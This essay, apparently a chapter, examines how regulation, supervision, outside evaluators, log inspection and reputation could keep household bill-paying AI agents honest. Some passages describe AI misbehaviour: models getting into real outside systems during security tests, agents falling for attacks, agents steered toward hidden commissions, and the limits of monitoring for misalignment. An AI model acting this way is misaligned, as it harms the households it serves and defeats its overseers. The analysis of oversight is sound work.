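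A provider could pass an audit because of a technical fault, even if nobody cheated. When Maier and colleagues first rebuilt the flight test from its published description, such a fault made their program report sponsored recommendations in only 4.7% of trials, instead of the roughly 65% they expected from the original results. The model that graded the answers had run out of room to write its verdict, so the program recorded every answer as unclear.

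A legal duty of care might not help the household, because a prudent person could reasonably choose a well-known bank that pays 3.8%. A duty of loyalty fits much better, because the provider took a secret commission while acting for the household, and that is enough for a breach. A court could order the provider to surrender the 60 dollars per household without working out which accounts were available on the day of the transfer. To recover the full 100 dollars, a household would have to prove its loss.

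Surrendering the profit does little to deter providers if they rarely get caught. With a 10% chance of detection, a provider that only has to give back its 60 dollars still keeps 54 on average. It would have to pay 600 dollars per household for steering to stop being profitable. In the Schwab settlement, about $52 million was surrendered profit and interest, and the other $135 million was a penalty. The total was about 3.6 times the amount surrendered, a multiple that would deter only a firm that thought its chance of getting caught was above 28%. Warner's draft would allow larger penalties by counting each user as a separate violation.

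For this task, the household could avoid relying on the provider's loyalty by giving the agent a fixed rule. The agent would use the insured account with the highest rate on a public list that the provider doesn't control, and report the top three rates after every move. Anyone could then check the choice in a minute. The rule works because savings accounts are simple enough to rank by a single number. It wouldn't work for car insurance, where the cheapest policy may leave out cover the household needs. There the agent has to use its discretion, and the household has to hope that nobody is paying the provider to influence the agent's choice.

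## Supervision: who may inspect and who may intervene

Only the provider holds the records that would show whether a commission steered agents toward the 3.8% account. The household has no right to see them, and an auditor the provider hires sees only what the provider agrees to show her. If the provider were a bank, a government examiner could demand the records. Supervision is, at its core, the continuing inspection of a firm by an authority that can demand information and order changes.

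### The powers of a bank supervisor

Three federal agencies share most of the work of supervising banks in the United States. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) licenses and supervises national banks, including most of the largest. The Federal Reserve and the FDIC supervise the other banks alongside state regulators.

Regulators' control starts before a bank opens. A company needs a licence to take deposits from the public, and regulators can refuse one if the owners are unfit or have invested too little. Once the bank is open, capital requirements make the owners keep enough of their own money in it to discourage bad bets, even ones no examiner hears about. The bank that could gain 15,000 dollars or lose 25,000 on an even bet had reason to take it, because its owners had only 5,000 dollars to lose. If a regulator made them put in 15,000, they would break even on average,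 and with more than that, they would lose on average.

Examiners can look into all of a national bank's affairs and question its staff under oath. At the largest banks they work on site all year. An outside accountant also checks the books, but the bank hires and pays the accountant, who can only publish a critical opinion or resign. An examiner usually starts with a written demand to fix the problem. If that fails, their agency can order the bank to stop a practice or repay customers, fine it, limit its growth, and ban its managers from banking for life. As a last resort, regulators can take the bank away from its owners. Once a bank's capital falls to 2% of its assets, the law generally gives them 90 days to do so.

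Bank examiners keep their findings secret, and a bank isn't allowed to tell customers what rating it received, partly because a bad rating could start a run. Depositors therefore can't check the supervisors' work any better than they can check the banker's.

Writing rules, examining firms and enforcing the law are separate jobs, and an agency may have the power to do one without the others. A rule such as Regulation E binds every firm it covers, and the agency normally has to publish a draft and respond to comments before adopting it. Examiners look at a single bank and can criticise bad management that no rule forbids. An agency uses enforcement to make an unwilling bank comply or to punish it. Agencies also issue guidance, which describes good practice but is not binding. Under the OCC's regulations, examiners may not formally criticise a bank merely for departing from guidance.

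Bank examiners rely heavily on judgement. Tahyar (2025), a lawyer who advises banks, told a House committee that examiners' work used to be more quantitative, but that they now assess matters like governance and the quality of management with too little accountability. An OCC (2024) speech describes supervision as a craft that requires "a nose for b.s." as well as fluency with ratios. Finding a weakness also doesn't ensure that it gets fixed. According to the same speech, a third of the large banks under the OCC had a poor rating for information technology in August 2024.

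### The false accounts at Wells Fargo

Wells Fargo had insured deposits and resident examiners while its staff were opening accounts that customers hadn't asked for. The bank set steep sales targets for its branches. Some employees met them by opening deposit accounts and applying for credit cards in customers' names, sometimes moving customers' money into the new accounts to make them look real. In 2016 the bank estimated that about two million accounts opened over four years were possibly false. A wider review the following year raised the estimate to 3.5 million.

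Most of these customers lost little or nothing. In the first count, about 85,000 deposit accounts had been charged roughly $2 million in fees, an average of about $24 each. Few people would investigate a loss that small. Deposit insurance didn't help, because the bank never came close to failing.

In 2017 the OCC reviewed its own performance and found that its examiners had known by January 2010 of 700 whistleblower complaints about abuse of the sales incentives. They raised the complaints with the executive in charge of the branches, but the review found no record that they had investigated the cause or checked what the bank did about it. The *Los Angeles Times* reported on the sales pressure in December 2013, and the city of Los Angeles sued in 2015. Federal regulators did not penalize the bank until September 2016. By then the bank had dismissed about 5,300 employees over the abuse, so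 its managers had known about it for a long time.

The sanctions were late but heavy. Wells Fargo paid $185 million in 2016 and another $3 billion in 2020 to settle criminal and civil investigations. In February 2018 the Federal Reserve barred it from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017 until it had fixed its controls, and lifted the limit in June 2025. The OCC banned the former chief executive, John Stumpf, from banking for life and fined him $17.5 million. Carrie Tolstedt, who had run the branches, pleaded guilty in 2023 to obstructing a bank examination by keeping information about the misconduct from the examiners.

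As at Silicon Valley Bank, the supervisors had the access and powers they needed but used them too late. A newspaper arguably did more than the OCC to detect the problem, but it couldn't have capped the bank's growth or removed anyone. Tolstedt would also have committed no crime by withholding the same facts from a reporter.

### AI in American bank examinations

In April 2026 the three federal agencies replaced their main guidance on the mathematical models that banks use, which dated from 2011. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2, describes how a bank should test a model, monitor it and assign responsibility for it. The agencies left out generative and agentic AI because, they said, both are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore covers a formula that scores loan applications but not an AI agent that can transfer customers' money.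 The agencies said they would soon ask for information about banks' use of AI.

An opinion article in American Banker argued that this left open who governs agents. It asked bankers whether they could name, without first making a phone call, the person accountable for each agent in their critical processes. State attorneys general raised the matter with Congress in September, as Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*.

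By June, the OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking about AI in every routine examination, mostly to gather facts, according to a Reuters report cited by Tolomia (2026). In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported that American regulators were also asking banks whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems.

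On 4 November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for these questions. Following a presidential order, it uses "super intelligence" for everything the law previously called artificial intelligence, regardless of how capable a system is. Its sixteen components are grouped under purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. The OCC wrote it with the help of AI, and a human reviewed and approved it.

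The OCC's main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of failure grow. A bank may classify an AI system by those consequences, by how much authority the bank hands to it (the "transfer of agency") and by how closely people oversee it, with less weight on technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps draft internal documents.

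By that standard, two agents running on the same model can belong in different classes. One that pays a telephone bill from an account with a 500-dollar limit needs little oversight, while one that can move the household's 20,000 dollars without asking needs much more, even if it makes fewer mistakes. Ranking agents this way is sensible because examiners can check an agent's permissions far more easily than they can predict what a language model will do.

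Oversight is harder to judge. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that a person "in the loop" approves an action before it takes effect, while a person "on the loop" monitors the system and must have the "practical ability to intervene". An employee who monitors 10,000 payments in an eight-hour day has less than three seconds for each, so an examiner could reasonably conclude that she has no practical ability to stop a bad one.

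The OCC's framework for examiners places no duties on banks. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) notes that the OCC doesn't even expect banks to assess themselves against it. But Schroeder's *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (2026) reports that banks typically follow such guidance closely. The examiners who ask the questions also rate the bank, so bankers have good reason to prepare answers.

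Customers' own agents get much less attention because the framework is about how banks use AI. According to Morrison Foerster, they come up under operational resilience, where a bank's plans for containing and recovering from failures may cover outside agents "that interact through bank channels". To protect the bank, an examiner might therefore ask how it would cut off a malfunctioning agent that had thousands of customers' logins. But an examiner who wanted to know whether the agent chose the right savings account for a household would need to ask the provider, which the OCC has no general right to inspect.

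### Singapore and Britain

In November 2025 Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, proposed guidelines on AI risk that, unlike the April guidance, expressly include AI agents. The guidelines would apply to all the financial institutions it regulates. Each institution would keep an inventory of its AI systems and assess them by their impact, their complexity and how far the business relies on them. In January 2026 another Singaporean agency published a voluntary framework for agents in every industry, which advises firms to limit an agent's access and autonomy before deploying it.

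In the same month, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened a review led by Sheldon Mills into how AI will change retail finance, including what happens when agents act for consumers. The Bank of England has focused on disruption. Anand and colleagues report that the Bank and the European Central Bank have pressed banks to improve their recovery plans.

Under existing British rules, payment initiation services generally need authorisation from the FCA, which can inspect them and withdraw that authorisation. A provider whose agent pays bills by bank transfer would probably need it. A provider that logs in with the customer's password instead of using the official connection might argue that it doesn't, and the FCA would have to challenge that argument.

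### Who supervises a provider that isn't a bank?

In April 2026 American regulators found out how little authority they have over the companies that build AI models. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software, and released it only to selected institutions. On the same day regulators called the heads of several large banks to the Treasury, according to Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law. *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve then went without access to the model for at least three months.

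*Wall Street Watchdogs Pause Some Cyber Exams After Mythos Shock* (Noonan, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reports that in May the Federal Reserve and the OCC paused some cybersecurity examinations of the largest banks to give the banks time to strengthen their systems. The regulators could summon bankers and reschedule examinations, but Anthropic decided who could test its Mythos model.

Under the Bank Service Company Act of 1962, bank regulators can examine work that an outside firm does for a bank as if the bank were doing it itself. Examiners can therefore inspect a provider at its offices if a bank hires it to run a bill-paying agent, but not if a household does, even though the software and the payments may be identical.

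European law has the same limit. Under rules that took effect in 2025, European authorities have designated 19 technology companies, including the largest cloud firms, as critical suppliers to finance. The authorities can inspect these companies and penalise them for withholding information, but they can only recommend changes. If a supplier refuses, national regulators can, as a last resort, make banks stop using it. This sanction wouldn't affect a provider that serves only households.

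American states license money transmitters, which receive customers' money and send it on. An agent that only gives instructions to the household's bank never holds the money, so its provider probably doesn't need a licence of this kind. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau adopted a rule in November 2024 to supervise the largest payment apps as it supervises large banks, but Congress repealed it in May 2025.

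Senator Warner's draft AI AGENT Act would create a registry of agents. Banks, shops and investigators could use it to find out which company is responsible for an agent and contact that company. But the registry would be a weak substitute for licensing unless someone could refuse to register unfit providers and remove those that misbehave. If banks had to turn away unregistered agents, removal would immediately shut a provider out of the payments business. The registrar would then need examiners to advise it on when to refuse or remove a provider.

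Standards could give those examiners criteria to check against. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, launched an initiative on AI agent standards in February 2026 that includes work on security and on how an agent proves its identity and authority. NIST can bring companies together and publish a good specification, but it doesn't inspect anyone, and companies can ignore its standards unless a law or contract requires them.

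Unlike private evaluators, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can compel a company to hand over documents and its executives to testify. In October 2026, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in a consumer protection inquiry. CBS News reported that the subpoenas sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios. But the FTC investigates suspected violations, usually after the harm has occurred, and has no staff stationed inside the companies. It might never investigate a provider whose engineers are careless but whose advertising is truthful.

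New York may come closest to having a bank-style supervisor for AI. Its RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, gives the department that supervises the state's banks an office to oversee large AI developers. The Act deals with catastrophic harm, however, so a missed rent payment would be outside the office's main concern.

### Evaluators who come by invitation

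In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside the leading AI companies. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) calls for every company to give them "ongoing, employee-like access" and cites the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent.

凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026) reports that Julie Andersen Hill, a banking law specialist and dean of the University of Wyoming's law school, rejected the comparison with bank supervision in remarks to CNBC. A bank supervisor can restrict a bank's growth, force out its managers or close it, while the proposed evaluators can only investigate and report. Hill said the evaluators look much like an internal compliance department if a company chooses them, controls what they see and can ignore their conclusions.

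Three reviews of Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, show what such an arrangement can and can't do. They cover catastrophic risks, such as models acting against their developers' wishes in high-stakes settings, not bill payments. But an evaluator of household agents would face the same problems of access and authority.

An invited evaluator can publicly disagree with the company that invited it. In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's February report on the risk that its models could automate research. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

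Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered the period up to July and called the risk from misaligned models low. METR's review of that claim, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), appeared on 20 October and was based only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change any conclusions while Anthropic checked the review.

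The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to its safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would have formed too favourable a view, which is a good argument for letting outsiders see the internal one. The review also depended heavily on Anthropic's choices, since the reviewers had no right to examine the records that the report summarised.

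The terms had improved by the next review. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's. Six METR staff received company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR had secured the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted.

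A companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but added that the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall pace and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. Publication may have put pressure on the company, but the filing doesn't show that it did.

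| | Bank examiner | METR in October | METR in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Any record, by law | The internal risk report | Extensive internal data, by agreement |
| Publication | Findings stay secret | Anthropic could veto or redact | Anthropic could redact, and METR could disclose that it had |
| Power to order changes | Yes | No | No |
| Who can end the access | Only lawmakers | Anthropic | Anthropic |

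METR does better than bank examiners in one respect, because the public can read its findings. The OCC's examiners could leave 700 complaints without follow-up for years partly because outsiders could not see what the examiners had been told.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes flatly that it is not. The essay points out that some METR staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, that METR shares a building with some of those employees, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has granted METR. The last point is the most serious. METR's published criticisms show that it can be independent in practice, but the household can't know how an evaluator would behave if it might lose access over a harsh finding.

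Financial ties create a similar problem. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Its other evaluators include the consulting firm Accenture, and the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has yet settled how to pay for independent evaluation, what evaluators should see or how they should report. Banks also pay for their own supervision, but the OCC sets the fees and banks can't withhold them.

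Evaluators also lack agreed standards. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system would try to escape human control. An evaluator of bill-paying agents would have an easier job, since they could check payment records to see whether an agent paid the right company the right amount, without having to understand its motives.

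### What software can inspect

An AI agent can leave a much fuller record than a bank clerk. The software that runs it can log every bill it read, every option it considered and every payment it requested. Bank examiners traditionally read a sample of loan files, and a sample can miss a rare fault. Suppose an agent mishandles one payment in 1,000. An examiner who reads 300 randomly chosen records has a 74% chance of seeing no error. If the provider has a million users who each make 48 payments a year, the 48 million records will contain about 48,000 mistakes. A program can read all the records and report every mistake it recognises.

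Anthropic has already inspected logs on a larger scale. In July it scanned about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three incidents in which its models had got into real outside systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a fourth incident, found later, and a wider search of 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%. Claude reviewed those, which is more than any team of human examiners could read, and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

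The first automated scan had missed the fourth incident because it wasn't given the right transcripts. Anthropic found them in August while assembling material to share with METR, an outside organization whose request helped bring them to light. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) gives another example, a gap in one of the company's automated safeguards that went unnoticed for eleven months.

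A provider could also falsify its logs. Cryptography makes later changes detectable if each entry includes a digital fingerprint of the one before and the provider regularly deposits the latest fingerprint with an outsider. The provider could still leave out an entry or write a false one. But the household's bank keeps a separate record of payments, so a supervisor could compare it with the agent's log and ask about any payment missing from the log.

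If a rule required such logs and let a supervisor's software read them, inspecting bill-paying agents could be cheaper and more thorough than inspecting banks. The supervisor should use a different model from the agents, because software running on the same model might miss the same problems. Some of the most important evidence would never appear in the logs. For example, the 60 dollars that the partner bank pays for each new customer is in a contract between two companies. To find it, an examiner needs the power to demand the contract, and the provider has to face a penalty for hiding it.

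### Who can switch an agent off

The household can stop its own agent by revoking the agent's credential, and can do so faster than any regulator could. But the household has to notice the problem first, and other users' agents that received the same faulty update will keep making the same mistake.

Banks and card networks can stop agents on a larger scale. If a provider's agents use registered tokens, a network can cancel all of those tokens within minutes. Several big banks have gone further and blocked outside agents altogether, which makes these banks the closest thing the agents have to a supervisor in the United States. But a bank that wants to keep its cheap deposits may block good agents along with bad ones, and it doesn't have to explain its decision to the provider's users.

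Stopping every agent at once can do harm if a million households have rent due the next morning. A supervisor with a bank regulator's powers could order the provider to go back to the previous version, keep essential payments running under human review, and refund the people it had charged twice. If the managers had concealed the fault, the supervisor could remove them. Software can restore the previous version and help with the payments and refunds, but someone still needs the authority to order an unwilling company to act.

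## Reputation: when a good name disciplines conduct

A provider outside any regulator's authority may still treat its users well because it wants to keep them. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out when that motive is strong enough. They assumed a market where no court enforces promises and no manager values honesty for its own sake. A firm can sell poor goods as good ones and keep the money it saves, but every customer learns of the deception before the next purchase and nobody buys from the firm again. The firm therefore keeps its promises only if the future profits it would lose are worth more than the one-off gain.

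Real customers may never find out, and a firm that knows this will count the loss for less. If *d* is the chance of detection, *V* the value of the business that detection would cost, and *G* the gain from cheating, honesty pays when

*d* × *V* > *G*

Suppose the household brings its provider a steady profit of 60 dollars a year. At a discount rate of 10%, that is worth 60 / 0.10 = 600 dollars today. A fund company then offers the provider a hidden 4% commission, or 800 dollars, if the agent moves the 20,000 dollars into its fund. The provider gains by taking it even if the household is certain to notice and leave. If there is only a 10% chance that the household notices and leaves, the provider's expected loss is 10% of 600 dollars, or 60 dollars.

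Cheating stops paying if a provider that is caught also loses enough other customers. At a 10% chance of detection, it would have to lose business worth 8,000 dollars, or 14 customers like this household, and one newspaper story could easily drive that many away. But a provider that can steer one household can steer all of them with the same instruction. If it takes 800 dollars from every customer, it comes out ahead even if exposure is certain and they all leave, because each was worth only 600 dollars.

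Slow cheating is harder to deter. Suppose the provider instead secretly takes 60 dollars a year from a partner bank, doubling its profit from the household to 120 dollars a year until the household notices and leaves. That income is worth 120 / (0.10 + *d*) dollars, where *d* is now the chance of detection each year. This is more than the 600 dollars from honest service whenever *d* is below 10%.

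Klein and Leffler's main result is that customers have to pay more than a service costs if they want the firm to value their return. If competition pushes the price down to cost, the firm earns nothing on future sales, so it has nothing to lose and always cheats. Klein and Leffler cite Adam Smith's observation that goldsmiths earned more than equally skilled workers because people trusted them with precious metals. With a 10% chance of detection and no word of mouth, the household's provider would refuse the commission only if it made over 800 dollars a year from the household, which is more than anyone would pay for help with four bills a month.

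Reputation therefore depends on four conditions:

- The party has a lasting identity, so that its past follows it.
- Customers can observe what it did.
- They report it honestly to others.
- The party has something to lose when its name suffers.

### What a good name was worth on eBay

Buyers on the auction site eBay usually pay strangers before receiving anything, and the site shows them how earlier buyers rated each seller. *The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) measured what those ratings were worth. One of the researchers, John Swanson, sold vintage postcards on the site and had a score above 2,000 with a single complaint. He prepared 200 matched pairs of lots and randomly chose which lot in each pair to sell under his established name and which to sell under one of seven new names with no history. He gave buyers the same service under every name.

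In the 198 pairs the researchers could use, buyers were willing to pay 8.1% more to the established name. The estimate is imprecise, and its 95% interval just includes zero. Even if it is accurate, a premium of about 1.20 dollars on a 15-dollar lot is a modest incentive. A seller who keeps one buyer's money and sends nothing gains as much as the premium brings in on a dozen later sales.

In a second test, some of the new names had one or two complaints on their record. Buyers didn't offer them less, though the sample was small, at 35 pairs. Buyers had reason to care about complaints. In earlier eBay data, sellers with a short record and one past problem got a neutral or negative rating on 2.5% of their next sales, compared with 0.7% for those with no past problem.

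Swanson was an equally careful dealer under all eight names, so his buyers trusted the seven new ones less than he deserved. Their caution was still reasonable, because a new name on eBay might have belonged to a cheat who had just dropped an old one.

### Cheap names and false crowds

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analyses what happens when people can change names freely. In its model, players meet at random, and each can cooperate or take advantage of the other. If names are permanent, players can refuse to cooperate with anyone who cheated last time, and that threat keeps everyone honest. But a cheat who can change names can return as a newcomer, so players have to treat all newcomers badly for a while, including honest ones, to deter cheats from starting again. The paper proves that no other arrangement sustains much more cooperation in a large population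 where a few players are malicious or make mistakes.

Friedman and Resnick suggest two remedies. The first is an entry fee for each new name, which lets people trust newcomers but keeps out those who would gain little by joining. To deter a provider from taking the 800-dollar commission and starting again, the fee would have to be around 800 dollars, or more if the provider could cheat many households before changing its name. The second is an authority that gives each person one permanent pseudonym per market, without revealing who they are.

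A cheat can also use many names at once, with some used to praise the others. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack. Douceur showed in *The Sybil Attack* that such attacks are always possible without a central authority to vouch for identities, except under unrealistic assumptions. So a reputation system meant to replace institutions may still need one to verify which names belong to different participants.

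Requiring proof of a sale doesn't prevent fake ratings. eBay accepted ratings only from people who had completed an auction with each other. For their second test, Resnick and colleagues got around this rule by buying items from their own new sellers through invented buyers, who then left complaints.

### What keeps its name when an agent changes?

A postcard dealer who changes names is still the same dealer, but it is unclear what has to stay the same in an AI agent for its record to remain useful. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) examines whether replacing an agent's model moves the agent to a new model or ends it, and whether two running copies with the same memory are both the original. It concludes that neither the model nor the harness is essential to an agent's identity over time.

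That answer suits a household that wants its updated agent to remember the landlord's account number, but not someone deciding whether to rely on the agent's payment record. The paper accepts that the model and harness still shape what the agent does, so after a model update, a thousand correct payments by the old model are weak evidence that the new one will pay correctly.

The same model can also behave differently in another setting. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Agent Identity Evals*, trace the instability to features of language models, including randomness, sensitivity to prompts and lack of memory between sessions. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026) tested whether deployed agents kept an identity that researchers wrote for them, and found that they selectively left out parts of it. In Saban's tests, models that resisted every hand-written attack when working as browser agents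 often fell for hand-written attacks when working as coding agents. An agent's good reputation for shopping may therefore be a poor guide to how it will handle paying bills.

The one large advantage of copying is that a version of an agent could earn a meaningful record before the next update replaces it. If a million households use the same version, it makes four million payments in its first month, far more than a human bookkeeper makes in a career, and each household can learn from the others' experience. But the record has to come from that same version, with the same tools and standing instructions, and somebody has to collect it honestly. Hardware attestation could confirm which version a household is using.

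### Conduct that users can't judge

Users can easily observe only some of an agent's conduct. If it doesn't pay the electricity bill, the company sends a reminder within weeks, but nothing prompts the household to look for a cheaper insurance policy if the agent chooses an overpriced one.

Reputation disciplines investment advice less well, because even a household that watches its returns closely can't tell bad advice from bad luck. Suppose an agent's biased choices lower returns by 1 percentage point a year compared with a fair alternative, while luck typically moves the difference by 5 points in either direction. The household would need (2 × 5 / 1)² = 100 years of returns to distinguish the average shortfall from luck by the usual standard of two standard errors. Pooling the results of many households would help only if their luck differed, and it wouldn't differ much if the agent had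 put them all in the same fund.

An honest user may therefore give five stars to an agent that has cost her thousands of dollars. Reputation can discipline agents much better when they pay telephone bills than when they invest savings, although a provider has most to gain by cheating on the savings.

### Public scores for agents

Tomašev and colleagues distinguish reputation, an agent's public history, from trust, the private threshold a user sets for a particular task. They describe three ways to record reputation. The first is an unalterable ledger of the outcome of every task. The second is a set of signed credentials, each certifying one skill, such as translating legal documents. The third is a score for how an agent works, including how clearly it explains its reasoning and whether it follows safety rules. They warn that an agent could inflate its score on a simple ledger by taking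 only easy jobs. Credentials for specific skills make that harder, but a user still has to decide whose signature to believe.

Developers have already built a public system of this kind. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed three registries on the Ethereum blockchain, for agents' identities, feedback about them and independent checks of their work. The first two went live in January 2026. A later draft makes each identity a transferable token, so a buyer can acquire an agent's good name without having earned it. The draft also warns that Sybil attacks remain possible, and it leaves others to work out which reviewers to trust.

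Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, examined all the registrations and ratings on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026, covering about 173,000 agents and 155,000 ratings.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings with no proof of payment or link to a task | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
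| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Typical cost of posting one rating | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |

The researchers flagged reviewers whose digital wallets had received their first money from the same source. This suggests coordination but doesn't prove it, since one company might fund many wallets for legitimate reasons. But they also found groups of reviewers moving from agent to agent and leaving the same scores and labels, which looks much more like the work of software than of satisfied customers.

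The standard's basic score is a plain average of the ratings, and the contract allows enormous values. A single rating of about −155,000 would have brought the most-rated agent's average to zero, from 99.9 across 1,552 ratings. Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would prevent this, but owners could still inflate their own agents' scores. If an agent has 10 ratings that average 80, its owner can raise the average to 90 with 10 perfect ratings from new wallets, which costs less than 3 cents on Base. The typical agent in the study needed one perfect rating to pass 90.

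The researchers could trace only about 70 cents in payments to the median agent on Base, so there was little to steal, and the study doesn't show that anyone lost money by believing a score. But 70 cents is still 259 times what it cost to push an agent's score past the threshold. The incentive to cheat would grow quickly if households began choosing bill-paying agents by their scores.

Xiong and colleagues recommend using the median rating instead of the average, tying each rating to a real payment, limiting the influence of reviewers who share a source of funds, and making reviewers risk a deposit. These changes would help, though an owner could still pay its own agent from another wallet and get the money back. *AgentValve* (2026) instead has honest agents decide how much trust to extend to others, and a cheat can't increase that amount by inventing more identities. This makes it harder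 for newcomers, who have to find someone willing to be the first to trust them.

A high reputation score can create a temptation to cheat. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that low-reputation agents should face spending caps and close oversight, while agents with a strong record get more freedom. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) describes how whoever controls an agent could exploit this by building a good record, using it for one large theft and returning under a new identity. Suppose the household raises its agent's limit from 500 to 20,000 dollars after the agent has paid the telephone bills perfectly for a year. The possible gain from cheating is now forty times larger, and the household has learned little from those small payments about how the controller will respond. The cap should therefore depend on how much the household can afford to lose, whatever the agent's score.

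Tomašev and colleagues also propose automatically cancelling an agent's credentials if its reputation falls suddenly. If ratings were as cheap as they are on Base, a competitor could submit bad ones and get a good agent's credentials cancelled for a fraction of a cent.

### The provider's reputation

The provider is a much better candidate for reputation than the agent. It has a registered name, customers and investors, which are harder to abandon than a blockchain identity. A bank's good name likewise survives changes of staff, because the owners who profit from the name have reason to hire carefully. A provider that has spent heavily on advertising has even more at stake, because it can't recover that money if its name becomes worthless.

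Customers may still blame the wrong firm. Klein and Leffler point out that if buyers can't tell which firm made a bad product, the whole industry loses sales, and each firm has less reason to maintain quality. When an agent pays the wrong builder, the fault could lie in the developer's model, the provider's harness or a forged invoice. A household usually can't tell which, so the developer and the provider can each hope the other gets the blame.

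Reputation also disciplines a firm less when the firm is in trouble. If a start-up has a 40% chance of closing each year, the household's 60 dollars a year is worth about 60 / (0.10 + 0.40) = 120 dollars to it, instead of 600. The 800-dollar commission is nearly seven times that. Such a firm is also the least likely to have money for refunds.

A famous name isn't enough by itself. Wells Fargo had one, but the losses from its false accounts were so small that for years its customers didn't recognize them as a shared problem. And even when a damaged reputation hurts a provider, its users still need another way to recover their losses. If the household discovers the commission and cancels its subscription, the provider keeps the 800 dollars.

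### Whom people say they trust

Surveys measure how much people trust AI agents, not whether the agents deserve it. Oliver Wyman's *Is trust the banks' hidden advantage?* reports that 42% of consumers said they wouldn't trust an AI agent to carry out transactions for them. The consulting firm ran the survey itself and doesn't give the sample size or the wording of the question. The other 58% may have included many who were unsure.

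In the same research, people trusted banks most to protect their personal data, ahead of technology platforms and AI developers. Oliver Wyman takes this as a sign that banks have an advantage in offering AI services. That may be right, but the published results don't include a direct question about whether people would prefer a bank's agent to an outside one, and trusting a bank to keep data safe is different from trusting it to choose a savings account. Oliver Wyman also has a financial services practice, so it has a commercial interest in telling banks that customers trust them.

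People may act differently from how they answer surveys. Some customers who gave outside agents their banking passwords may have judged those agents carefully, while others may have just wanted to save time.

A household could also sensibly prefer its bank's agent just because it would have a stronger claim against the bank for a wrong payment. That preference would not show which agent pays bills more accurately. To compare their accuracy, both providers would have to publish error rates for each version of their agent, including errors that users never noticed.

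## Whether trust can be built with no state behind it

An established reputation on eBay raised the price of a postcard by about 8%. Among eleventh-century Maghribi traders, losing a good reputation could end a merchant's career. These traders regularly sent valuable goods to agents weeks away by sea. If they could do this without a state to enforce their agreements, a household might be able to rely on an AI agent without one too.

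### The Maghribi traders

The Maghribis were Jewish merchants from North Africa, Sicily and Spain who traded throughout the Muslim Mediterranean. A merchant in Old Cairo who wanted to sell goods in Palermo needed an agent there, and the agent could report a lower price than he had received and keep the difference. Greif (1993), in *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade*, argued that the traders solved this problem by forming a coalition. Members hired only one another as agents, and no member would hire an agent who had cheated any of them. If a known cheat later hired agents himself, they could cheat him without damaging their reputations.

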